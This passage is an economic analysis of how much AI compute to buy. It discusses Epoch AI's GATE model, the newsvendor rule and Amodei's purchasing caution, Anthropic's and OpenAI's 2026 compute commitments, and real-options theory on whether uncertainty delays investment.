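C is effective compute, g is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, I is spending on new chips, H is the computation a dollar of hardware provides per year, and S is algorithmic efficiency. The first term reflects that a better algorithm improves every chip already in service, while better hardware helps only when somebody buys it. The second term assumes that 30% of compute is lost each year as chips fail or become obsolete.

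Larger training runs automate more kinds of work. In the default settings, AI can already do 10% of tasks at the start of 2025. Further automation begins when effective training compute reaches roughly 10^30.5 operations, tens of thousands of times the largest run at the start of 2025. Each tenfold increase after that automates about another 15% of all tasks, until every task is automated at 10^36.5 operations. Developers can make up for part of a shortfall in training compute by letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

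The rest of the compute runs "digital workers". The easiest tasks need 10^15 operations per worker per year and the hardest 10^24. The upper figure is based on an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100. Epoch AI assumes that AI will be less efficient than a brain, so in GATE the hardest tasks take about 30 H100s per worker until algorithms improve.

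Digital and human workers then use buildings, machines and other capital to produce output. Each year, an imaginary planner divides that output among consumption, chips, research and ordinary capital to make households as well off as possible over time. Buying chips very quickly costs disproportionately more, because factories take about two years to build.

### What GATE recommends, and why

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend less than 1% of world output in 2026. Potlogea and Ho explain that the planner would invest so much because the world pays $50 trillion a year for labour. If AI can take over nearly all of that work, getting there even a year sooner is worth trillions of dollars.

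They also tested more cautious assumptions. Letting developers capture only part of the benefit of their research hardly changed investment in the first year. Doubt about what AI can do had a larger effect: when they also gave the planner a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks, investment fell to about 15% of world output, which is still around $16 trillion.

Most of this spending is not yet demand from routine use. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, explains that the planner invests before AI creates much value because it expects a large return later. The $25 trillion is therefore an extreme case of buying chips in the hope of better models. A planner who knew that automation would stop at 30% would have much less reason to spend it.

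The result depends heavily on Epoch AI's assumptions. GATE assumes that enough compute can eventually automate any task, even physical work, and that digital workers need no robots to do it. It also assumes that firms adopt AI as soon as it is worthwhile and that training data never run out. Leaving out all technical progress outside AI works in the opposite direction from these assumptions. Epoch AI calls the immediate jump in investment unrealistic and advises against reading the results as precise predictions. Its guide to the model says they are not Epoch AI's own forecasts.

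In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin objected mainly that Epoch AI had little basis for the curve in its model that links compute to automation. Nobody knows the right value for the range of compute over which automation happens, and when Fradkin changed that setting, the growth surge moved by a year. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings he could and still got world economic growth of 10% a year in 2030. Both gave the model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 about a one in a thousand chance.

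Benzell and Fradkin also doubted that a single planner could represent a race between companies. Benzell pointed out that five leading developers duplicate much of each other's training, so the world gets less capability from its compute than GATE assumes. This duplication increases chip sales for as long as it lasts. Fradkin thought GATE probably makes a larger error by leaving out that companies invest too little in a technology when others get most of the benefit. But both liked that GATE separates training from inference and counts AI workers by the compute they need.

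GATE therefore supports the claim that if AI can eventually do nearly all work, spending on compute could reasonably be many times what it is now. It offers little evidence about whether or when AI will get that far.

### A chip for every person

Some industry leaders talk as if the routine use of AI had no practical limit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wants every person to have a dedicated GPU working for them even while they sleep, according to TechRadar's *You really want every person to have their own dedicated GPU*. He said this would take 10 billion GPUs. If each GPU cost $40,000 and lasted five years, they would cost $80 trillion a year, nearly three-quarters of world output.

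Ten billion accelerators at 1.1 kilowatts each would draw 11 terawatts (0.011 petawatts), about two-thirds of all the energy people now use, including fuel for transport and heating. TechRadar objects that they would need petawatts, which is about a hundred times too high. Brockman's plan could work only if chips became far cheaper and more efficient, or if "dedicated" came to mean a small share of a chip.

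OpenAI has an interest in such claims because it has to persuade investors and suppliers to finance compute years before customers pay for it. Nvidia sells the chips that run inference, agents and robots, which Jensen Huang made central to his March 2026 keynote (*Transcript*, 2026). Dylan Patel's firm sells research on the build-out. In his introduction to their August 2026 interview, *Dylan Patel*, Dwarkesh Patel mentions more than $10 trillion of total AI capital expenditure by the end of the decade. The claims may still be right, but they are weaker evidence than customers' purchases.

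Supply would limit even the one-billion-accelerator case, which needs 1,100 gigawatts of electricity, equal to about 7% of the world's total energy use. The world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Kandek reports that Dylan Patel thinks chip manufacturing will be a tighter limit than power in the long run, because it depends on ASML's most advanced machines. A long shortage would keep prices high and limit AI use to the most valuable work.

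### The case for slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products as separate processes. When factories first got electricity, owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and the work done in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need similar changes for AI, and to move especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

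Electricity eventually became a necessity, so AI may too, even if they are right. But the delay would matter greatly to chip makers, and chips bought too early would wear out before there were enough users for them. If the installed base took twenty years to grow from the 15 million H100-equivalents Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 to the 100 million accelerators needed in the ten-to-one case, it would grow by only 10% a year. Even if buyers also replaced a fifth of the base in the first year, they would need only 4.5 million accelerators that year, about half as many as they added in 2025.

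Dwarkesh Patel gave Amodei an example of why adoption might be slow. He had tried for years to build AI tools for his podcast, including one to pick the best clips from a transcript. The models did "a seven-out-of-ten job", he said, but he could not help them improve over time as he could with an employee, so he still hired people. He also asked why there was no visible surge in new software if AI had made programmers so productive.

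Amodei's most extreme example of slow adoption was the polio vaccine, which health workers are still trying to bring to the remotest places decades after its invention. He thought that even a very powerful AI system might increase revenue three- to tenfold a year. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, which would be about 4.6-fold growth if sustained for a year.

That is much too fast for a transition that takes decades, at least among Anthropic's customers. But many of them are programmers, an unusually easy case for AI adoption, so we can infer little from their spending about when hospitals or building firms will follow.

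### Work that AI cannot do

Even if people adopt AI quickly, tasks that are hard to automate could limit demand for chips. An architect's office that can produce a hundred times as many drawings with AI still has to wait for planning permission and builders. Economists call this a bottleneck, and it is weaker when more of one kind of work can easily make up for a lack of another.

In GATE, a negative number called ρ sets this strength. Suppose AI provides unlimited labour for a share f of tasks, while people keep doing the others as before. The economy's combined labour input is then multiplied by:

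(1 − f)^(1/ρ)

| Share of tasks automated | Default (ρ = −0.65) | Strongest bottleneck allowed (ρ = −5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 times | 1.07 times |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 1.15 times |
| 90% | 35 times | 1.6 times |

In the case with the strongest bottleneck, unlimited AI labour for 90% of tasks raises total output by less than 60%. Firms would soon have all the digital workers they could use, and another chip would be worth very little to them. People could raise output somewhat by moving into the jobs AI can't do, but some of those moves, such as from programming to surgery, would take more than a year of retraining.

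Potlogea and Ho found that stronger bottlenecks usually slowed growth in GATE without preventing a large acceleration. Even with uncertainty, underinvestment in research and workers who could not change jobs, the simulated economy grew by 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. But in GATE more compute eventually automates the remaining tasks, so no bottleneck is permanent. If some work always needs a human body, a licence or another person's trust, the limits in the table would last. Benzell and Fradkin also criticised the use of one ρ for the whole economy, which implies that trimming hedges can substitute for driving buses as easily as any task can for another.

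### How capable AI would have to be

AI can become a necessity long before it can do everything. It has to be reliable enough at some common task that firms stop employing people to do it, and cheap enough that firms use it all day. This is easiest to check in programming.

Amodei described several stages. AI first writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. Later it does 90% of everything programmers do today, including testing and writing design documents, and then all of it. He expects the need for programmers to fall by 90% only after that. By early 2026, AI had reached the first stage at Anthropic and some of its customers, and some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote any code.

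Amodei proposed his stages in reply to Patel, who had compared AI with compilers, the programs that turn code into instructions for a processor. Patel said that compilers also write all the lines of software, so the share of lines AI writes is a poor measure of productivity, and Amodei agreed. Programmers could not work without compilers, yet compilers created no boom in processors because they need little computation. To keep chip factories busy, AI must both be indispensable and need a lot of computation, and coding agents at least meet the second condition.

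Programming also has an advantage over most occupations because, as Patel pointed out, the code itself records much of what a new employee would need to learn. A video editor spends months learning an employer's tastes, most of which nobody writes down. Amodei thought that models might manage such work by reading much more material at once, or that within a year or two developers might teach them to learn on the job. He also said that models still had to become more reliable at operating a computer, though their score on one test of this had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months.

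Suppose 30 million people program for a living. If every ten of them shared an accelerator, they would need 3 million accelerators, at a cost of $24 billion a year. Programmers may already be using AI at about this rate, since Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, though much of that went to research. If each programmer used a whole accelerator, they would need 30 million, twice as many as the world had at the end of 2025, at a cost of $240 billion a year.

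Even that is only about a third of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Routine use alone could support today's spending only if AI became as necessary in many other occupations as it is becoming in programming, or if each programmer kept several accelerators busy.

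## How a developer decides how much compute to buy

A developer that wants more compute in 2028 has to order most of it in 2026 or early 2027. If it orders too little, it can't serve all its customers, but if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay the bill. Dario Amodei described Anthropic's purchasing this way, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO*. Economists' standard answer to this kind of problem is the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

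### The newsvendor rule

Let Cu be the profit lost for each unit the buyer is short, and Co the loss on each unit left over. Let F(q) be the probability that demand turns out no higher than q. A buyer who has already ordered q units and considers one more will need it with probability 1 − F(q), which gains Cu, and will waste it with probability F(q), which loses Co. Ordering more pays until the two sides balance:

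F(q) = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

The buyer should therefore order enough to meet demand at that percentile of its forecast range. The rule suits compute well because nobody can save unused chip time and sell it later.

In the simplified figures that Amodei gave Dwarkesh Patel, $1 of inference compute supports $3 of revenue. A developer therefore loses $2 of profit for each $1 of compute it is short, and wastes $1 for each $1 it doesn't need. Because a shortage loses twice as much as a surplus of the same size, the developer should buy enough compute to have a two-thirds chance of meeting demand. Suppose it thinks customers could need anything from $10 billion to $100 billion of compute next year, with every amount equally likely. It should order $70 billion, although it expects demand of $55 billion.

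Spare chips can also run experiments. If research recovers half the value of spare compute, Co falls to 0.5 and the percentile rises to 80, or $82 billion in the example. Losing customers permanently also raises the percentile. If each dollar of missing compute costs another $2 of later profit, Cu is 4 and the percentile is again 80. A price war lowers it. If $1 of compute supported only $1.50 of revenue, Cu would be 0.5 and the developer should buy to the 33rd percentile.

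### When one bad year can end the company

A developer with large fixed obligations may not get another chance after misjudging demand, whereas a newsvendor can try again the next day. In the example, a developer with no savings and no other costs that ordered $70 billion of compute could not pay for it if customers needed less than $23.3 billion worth, which has a 15% chance of happening.

Let B be the value of the company's future that bankruptcy would destroy, and r the rise in the probability of bankruptcy from ordering one more unit. The best order then satisfies:

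F(q) = (Cu − B × r) ÷ (Cu + Co)

In the example, once the order is above $30 billion, each extra $1 billion of compute raises the probability of bankruptcy by 1/270. Below $30 billion, revenue covers the cost of the compute even at the lowest possible demand.

| Value destroyed by bankruptcy | Best order | Percentile of demand | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $70 billion | 67th | 15% |
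| $100 billion | $59 billion | 54th | 11% |
| $200 billion | $48 billion | 42nd | 7% |
| $300 billion | $37 billion | 30th | 2% |
| $360 billion or more | $30 billion | 22nd | 0% |

A developer whose future is worth more should take less risk on next year's demand when it orders compute. The table is calculated as if the developer bore all its losses. In a real bankruptcy, cloud companies and lenders would bear some of them, so a developer that cared only about its shareholders would order somewhat more than the table shows.

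Amodei uses a simpler rule. He wants Anthropic to be able to pay for its compute even in a 10th-percentile scenario, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. This rule lets a developer order much more compute than customers would need in that scenario, because each dollar of compute they use brings in more than a dollar of revenue. In the example, demand at the 10th percentile is $19 billion of compute, which brings in $57 billion of revenue. The developer can therefore order $57 billion of compute, enough to cover demand up to the 52nd percentile. If each dollar of compute supported only $2 of revenue, it could order $38 billion, which would cover demand only up to the 31st percentile.

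The same budget has to pay for research. If the developer wanted half of the $57 billion for research, it would have $28.5 billion left to serve customers, although it could shift chips from research to customers in a year when demand was high.

### Why Amodei orders less than he might need

At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei called the range of possible futures a "cone of uncertainty". He did not know whether Anthropic's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026, according to *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, a report from the event in the newsletter Sources. But the company already had to decide how much compute to buy for 2027, because a data centre takes one to two years to build. He said Anthropic's profit margins determined how large an error it could survive.

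He gave the full argument to Patel in February 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match, or $5 trillion over five years. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could keep the company from going bankrupt.

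That example leaves no room for error, because it sets the cost of compute equal to expected revenue. With the margins Amodei uses elsewhere in the interview, $100 billion of compute, half of it for research, supports $150 billion of revenue. A developer expecting $1 trillion in revenue would then buy about $667 billion of compute and could survive on $800 billion of revenue. It would still fail in the other two cases he mentioned. Revenue at the end of 2027 would be $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late.

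So the faster a developer expects to grow, the more a mistake about timing costs it. Suppose that it buys compute for its planned revenue at Amodei's ratio of 1.5 to 1. It starts losing money when revenue falls below two-thirds of the plan. If revenue grows by a factor of g each year, the longest delay it can take without a loss, in years, is:

log 1.5 ÷ log g

| Planned growth per year | Revenue if growth comes a year late, as a share of the plan | Longest delay without a loss |
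|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10% | 2 months |
| 5-fold | 20% | 3 months |
| 3-fold | 33% | 4 months |
| 1.5-fold | 67% | 12 months |

A developer that lost money by buying too much compute could survive a bad year if it had savings, or lenders who still believed in its growth. Google could cover the same loss from its advertising profits, which is one reason a hyperscaler can order more boldly than a developer that owns little besides its models.

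Amodei said that Anthropic therefore buys enough compute for revenue in the hundreds of billions, not the trillions, and accepts that it may have to turn some customers away. He expected its orders to cover fairly strong growth but not a tenfold rise every year. He thought Anthropic could take somewhat more risk than a company that sells mainly to consumers, because businesses are less fickle. He suspected that some rivals had not "written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand the risks they were taking.

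### Patel's objection

Amodei also expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years. Patel thought nobody who believed that would buy compute so cautiously, and said he would happily pay $5 trillion for enough to run such a country. If drug companies and banks were slow to use the AIs, he argued, the AIs could start their own companies, or the developer could use them to build better AI.

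Amodei answered that diffusion was the main uncertainty, because it could delay the revenue even if the technology arrived on time. A developer that had ordered $10 trillion of compute for mid-2027, which is more than the world could produce by then, would go bankrupt if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead.

Amodei also asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would achieve much more than $300 billion. He assumes logarithmic returns, so the increase would yield about half the improvement of a tenfold increase. Patel said the difference would matter if a competitor was buying $1 trillion of compute. Amodei agreed that it would matter somewhat, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

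In terms of the newsvendor rule, Patel is arguing that Co is small. If AI researchers can make good use of any spare compute, little is wasted, and the developer should order close to the top of the range. But the developer has to pay for that compute every month, while the research brings in revenue only later, through a better model that customers may be slow to adopt. Patel's argument therefore applies best to a developer that has a lot of cash or whose suppliers will accept later payment.

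Patel concluded that Amodei's purchases would make just as much sense for someone who expected AI to take ten years to generate trillions of dollars. That seems right for orders covering the next two years, because a buyer who doesn't know whether the revenue will arrive in 2027 or 2028 has to be nearly as careful as one who expects it in 2035. But Amodei finds it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. If he still thinks so in 2028, Anthropic should be ordering far more compute for 2030 than a sceptic would.

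### Profit as a forecasting error

Anthropic had told investors that it would become profitable in 2028. Patel asked why it would want to, since that might be the best time to spend everything on more compute. Amodei replied that companies in this industry mostly make a profit when they have underestimated demand and a loss when they have overestimated it.

With $100 billion of compute, and research using whatever customers leave over, the results would be:

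| Compute that customers need | Revenue | Compute left for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |
| $33 billion | $100 billion | $67 billion | $0 |
| $50 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $75 billion | $225 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion |

In the last row the developer is very profitable, but it has half as much research compute as it wanted and may fall behind with its next model. In the first row it loses money, but its researchers have more chips than they planned. Amodei called this a "hellish demand prediction problem". Patel suggested that a company predicting profits must be planning to buy too little compute. Amodei denied this because, in his figures, a developer that forecasts demand exactly also makes $50 billion in profit, as the third row shows.

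A developer can lose money even when each of its models is profitable, if it spends much more on training each new one. In another of Amodei's examples, a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $4 billion the next year, with $1 billion spent on inference, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. Meanwhile, the developer is spending $10 billion on training the next model, so the company as a whole loses money. Amodei expects the losses to end when training budgets stop multiplying, as they eventually must.

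### How the forecast turned out in 2026

By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was ahead of the tenfold growth path that Amodei had refused to buy compute for, and far above the $20–50 billion he had thought likely. Smooth growth from $10 billion at the start of the year to $100 billion at the end would have put annualized revenue at about $42 billion in the middle of the third quarter. Anthropic's actual revenue that quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate. At the end of October, the tenfold path would have reached $68 billion, and Anthropic reported $81 billion.

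But growth was slowing. Growing tenfold in a year requires growth of about 78% each quarter, and growth in the third quarter was 47%. At that pace the annual rate would be about $105 billion at the end of 2026 and $480 billion a year later. A developer that had bought even $667 billion of compute a year for the end of 2027 would still face a ruinous loss. Anthropic has so far lost sales in 2026 because of Amodei's caution, but the bet Patel had in mind would probably have gone badly.

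Anthropic ordered too little compute in advance and had to rent more at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's amended filing that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter. Anthropic told investors that this cost "significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. It had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before.

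Anthropic did not disclose how much more it paid for short-term compute than it would have under long contracts, but the difference can be roughly estimated. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77% to $9.86 billion, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If it had spent as much per dollar of revenue as in the second quarter, the total would have been about $8.2 billion, or $1.7 billion less. If that whole difference came from the higher price of short-term compute, Anthropic paid roughly 50% more for that compute than it would have under long contracts. The true figure could be lower, because some of the additional compute may have gone to research, or higher, because Anthropic was using its chips more efficiently than before.

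A premium of $1.7 billion is small next to the sales Anthropic would have lost without the extra chips. If a developer can always rent short-term compute at 50% above the normal price, being $1 short costs it 50 cents instead of $2. The newsvendor calculation, with Cu at 0.5 and Co at 1, then has it order in advance only up to the 33rd percentile of its forecast demand. This strategy fails if everyone runs short at once and no chips are left to rent. Anthropic found $5 billion worth in a tight market, but the shortage still held back its growth for part of the year.

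The results only partly fit Amodei's account of profit. Demand beat his forecast, and Anthropic had an operating profit in the second quarter, long before 2028. But in the third quarter, the company made a loss even though demand was stronger still. His example leaves out that a developer short of compute can buy more at the last minute at a high price, which can reduce its profit. The loss also includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion despite the expensive compute.

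### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, nearly all for compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the schedule:

| Period | Amount |
|---|---|
| Year to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $381 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion |

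The first payment alone is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Cape Fear Advisors project two paths for Anthropic's revenue over the four quarters from October 2026. If growth continues at the third quarter's pace, revenue will be $193.6 billion, and the $70.7 billion in payments will take 37 cents of each dollar. If growth slows, revenue will be $81.7 billion, and the payments will take 87 cents. Compute took 58 cents in the third quarter, so the range of plausible outcomes is wide even for the next twelve months.

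Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash when it filed to go public in October, by Mowshowitz's reading, and raised another $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). If its revenue stayed at the October rate of $81 billion a year, it would take in about $344 billion by the end of 2030. That revenue and the cash would cover the $451.6 billion due by then and leave about $105 billion for salaries and everything else. If revenue fell by half and stayed there, the money would run out before then. The commitments therefore seem roughly consistent with Amodei's 10th-percentile rule, as long as he considers a lasting fall in revenue very unlikely.

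Some of the $900.9 billion is more firmly committed than the rest. Anthropic's contracts with its three main cloud suppliers are take-or-pay, meaning it must pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum payments at $276.2 billion, with $121.3 billion going to Google, $110.0 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so if a data centre is late, the payments are too. Anthropic can leave these contracts if a supplier seriously breaches them and does not fix the breach, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026).

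Other arrangements might never take effect. When the total stood at $895.4 billion, about $213.8 billion (24%) depended on conditions or came with a right to terminate. Some suppliers still had to find financing, buildings or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure a lease. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion was due by September 2027. Anthropic can therefore count on most of the next year's obligations going ahead, but it could lose much of its later capacity even if it still wants the chips.

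The SpaceX contracts are the most flexible. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that between May and October 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. The first agreement costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Two agreements together will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the compute is delivered. Either side can end them on 90 days' notice once their initial periods expire in January and March 2027, so Anthropic could leave both by the end of May 2027.

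SpaceX probably supplied most of the expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. It reported $5.03 billion of revenue from an unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, and that is close to Anthropic's $5.0 billion. Neither company has confirmed the link. Cape Fear Advisors expects that Anthropic would drop these contracts first, because Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that arrives.

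The right to give notice protects Anthropic from having too much compute, but SpaceX has that right too and may want the chips for its own AI business. If SpaceX gave notice in January, Anthropic could lose this capacity in April, before most of the replacement was ready, and be left with too little compute.

Anthropic also postpones part of the decision. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips in data centres that partners run for it. It first secures the space and power, which take the longest, and orders the chips, which are the most expensive part, only when its needs are "more certain".

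### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its latest commitments to suppliers are more than 80 times the roughly $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had yet to earn in June.

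Customers' freedom to leave matters only if they use it, and so far they have spent more instead. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% in September, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. But AI was improving very fast during that period, so the figure is weak evidence of what customers would do if a rival offered a better model or if their finance departments decided they were paying too much.

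Anthropic is trying to shift some of the uncertainty about demand to its customers by offering discounts to those who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Even if every customer signed for two or three years, Anthropic would still have to guess demand for the rest of a lease that runs to 2045.

### OpenAI's larger bet on slower growth

Fortune reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had signed infrastructure deals worth more than $1 trillion. In February 2026, OpenAI gave investors a lower target of about $600 billion for compute by 2030. A July presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion, 43% more. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the later figure may include infrastructure that the earlier one left out, so the real increase could be smaller.

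OpenAI expected revenue to grow about 77% a year, from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. This is far slower than the tenfold annual growth in Amodei's example, so a delay would do less damage. At Amodei's margins, OpenAI could take a delay of more than eight months without a loss, but its plan does not have those margins. If revenue grows at a steady rate, it will total about $760 billion over the five years, less than the planned spending on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI would spend $1.13 on these costs for each dollar of revenue, nearly twice Anthropic's 58 cents in the third quarter.

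OpenAI therefore plans to depend on outside money even if its forecast is right. It expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it would take in between 2026 and 2030, down from the roughly $305 billion it had projected in May. The expected shortfall could shrink while the compute plan grew because partners pay for much of the construction, and their spending does not appear in OpenAI's cash flow.

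AIStockWire, a market newsletter, counts $730.4 billion in signed compute contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, excluding data-centre leases. About $300 billion of OpenAI's total is with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Public documents don't show whether OpenAI can withdraw from $688 billion of its contracts. Anthropic had to publish its terms to sell shares, and $441.7 billion of its contracts are non-cancellable. Anthropic may look more tightly bound than OpenAI only because it has disclosed more.

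The two companies' signed contracts are now similar in size, although Amodei warned throughout the winter about rivals committing too much. At DealBook he said a company could overextend itself if its deals required revenue of $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic's obligations through 2030 average about $106 billion a year. To keep compute at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, it would need revenue averaging about $183 billion a year.

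Anthropic's revenue was running at eight times its December level by the time it disclosed these commitments, which makes them less inconsistent with Amodei's caution than they seem. In November 2025 it had announced plans to spend $50 billion on American data centres (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). It signed or amended $245 billion of contracts after June 2026, when it had already seen much of that year's growth. Amodei's rule limits what Anthropic can order at a given level of revenue, so it allows a much larger order when revenue grows eightfold in a year.

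## Whether uncertainty delays investment or hastens it

A buyer that has to order compute today can use the newsvendor rule to work out how much to order. But most buyers could wait a few months to see how good the next models are. Economists call the right to invest later, without any duty to do so, a real option. A company that invests today gives up this option, so the option's value is part of the cost of investing.

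Suppose a data centre costs 100. Next year it will be worth either 180 or 60, with equal probability, depending on how useful AI turns out to be. The company discounts future money at 10% a year. If it builds now, it will have an asset worth 120 on average next year, or 109 in today's money, so it gains 9. If it waits a year, it builds only in the good case. That gives it an even chance of gaining 80, which is worth 36 today, four times the gain from building now.

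### When it pays to wait

Waiting has value if a company can postpone an investment but can't undo it. Pindyck argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment spending meets both conditions. He and Avinash Dixit later wrote the standard textbook on the subject, *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994).

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derives a rule for when to stop waiting. A company should invest now only if:

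cost of delay > probability that news will reveal a mistake × average size of the mistake

In the example, there is a 50% chance that next year's news will show that the investment would lose 40. Waiting for the news therefore avoids an average loss of 20, or 18 in today's money. Delay costs nothing here, and it saves another 9 because the company pays the 100 a year later. In total, waiting is better by 27.

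A real data centre would earn money during that year, and a company that waited would lose that income. If the first year's income is more than 27, the company should build now. Epoch AI's estimates imply that owning and running a data centre costs about 19 a year for every 100 invested. A cloud company that rents out the compute at that price would earn only about 19 in the first year, so it should wait. At Amodei's ratio of revenue to compute, a developer would take in 58, so it should build now if it already has the customers.

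Under Bernanke's rule, only possible bad news affects the choice between investing now and waiting. If the good case were worth 1,000 instead of 180, building now would be worth 382 and waiting 409. Waiting would still be better by 27, because a company that waits can still build if the news is good. A huge possible payoff from AI is therefore not in itself a reason to hurry.

Uncertainty is a reason to delay buying chips only if buyers will soon learn more. If nobody will know for ten years whether AI can run a company by itself, a buyer who waits a year learns little about that question and loses a year's income from the chips.

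Bernanke also mentions a firm choosing between buying today's computer and waiting for a better, cheaper one. If the price of the whole data centre fell as fast as the price of AI computation, by a factor of about 1.3 a year, the data centre would cost 77 next year, and waiting would be worth 47 instead of 36.

His main example is an economy that imports energy, just after exporters have formed a cartel. Investors can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it. Both kinds earn something whether or not the cartel lasts, but for a time investors buy neither, because they could be stuck with the wrong kind. When the cartel has lasted long enough to convince them it will survive, they spend all the money they have held back on energy-saving machines. Buyers of AI chips have a similar choice between flexible GPUs and chips designed for a narrower range of models. If they became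 unsure which kind they would need, sales could stop for a while and then jump, even if everyone expected AI to be profitable.

### How much better than break-even

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculate how valuable a project has to be before a company should stop waiting. In their model the value of the project drifts up and down at random, and the company can invest at any time for a fixed cost. It should invest when:

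value ÷ cost = b ÷ (b − 1)

The number b is the positive solution of ½σ²b(b − 1) + αb = r, where σ is the standard deviation of yearly changes in the project's value, α is the value's expected growth rate and r is the discount rate. If α is zero and σ² equals r, b is 2 and the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. With a discount rate of 2%, σ² equals r when the standard deviation is 14%, which is less than the stock market's.

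McDonald and Siegel also consider an opportunity that might suddenly disappear. This has the same effect as a higher discount rate, since in both cases later profits count for less. With a discount rate of 10% and no expected growth, their formula gives these ratios of value to cost:

| Chance that the opportunity disappears within a year | Standard deviation of 30% | Standard deviation of 60% |
|---|---|---|
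| 0% | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 26% | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 63% | 1.2 | 1.5 |

In every row, more uncertainty makes the company wait for a better deal before investing, but it accepts a much less favorable deal when the opportunity may not last.

### When a rival may get there first

An opportunity usually disappears because another company takes it. In the data centre example, waiting is worth 36 if the opportunity is sure to survive, but only 9 if its chance of survival is one quarter. If the chance is lower than that, building now is better.

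With a larger payoff, a much smaller risk is enough:

| Value in the good case | Build now | Wait | Risk of losing the opportunity above which building now is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 9 | 36 | 75% |
| 300 | 64 | 91 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 382 | 409 | 7% |

A huge payoff is a reason to invest early only if waiting could mean losing the opportunity. In that case, even a small risk of losing it means a large expected loss. Companies that expect extremely capable AI may therefore buy chips early even though they are unsure it will arrive.

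*Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) models several firms that watch each other while deciding when to expand. Competition removes most of the value of waiting, so the firms invest as soon as they expect a project to do slightly better than break even. *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (Mason and Weeds, 2003) finds that uncertainty can even speed up investment when being first is an advantage and each firm's profit depends on whether others invest.

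A firm can also benefit from going second, because it can avoid the pioneer's mistakes. If every firm hopes that another will go first, they may all wait too long. In AI, falling training costs let a follower match last year's best performance cheaply, so a developer has good reason to hurry only if it can earn enough before followers catch up.

### Long building times

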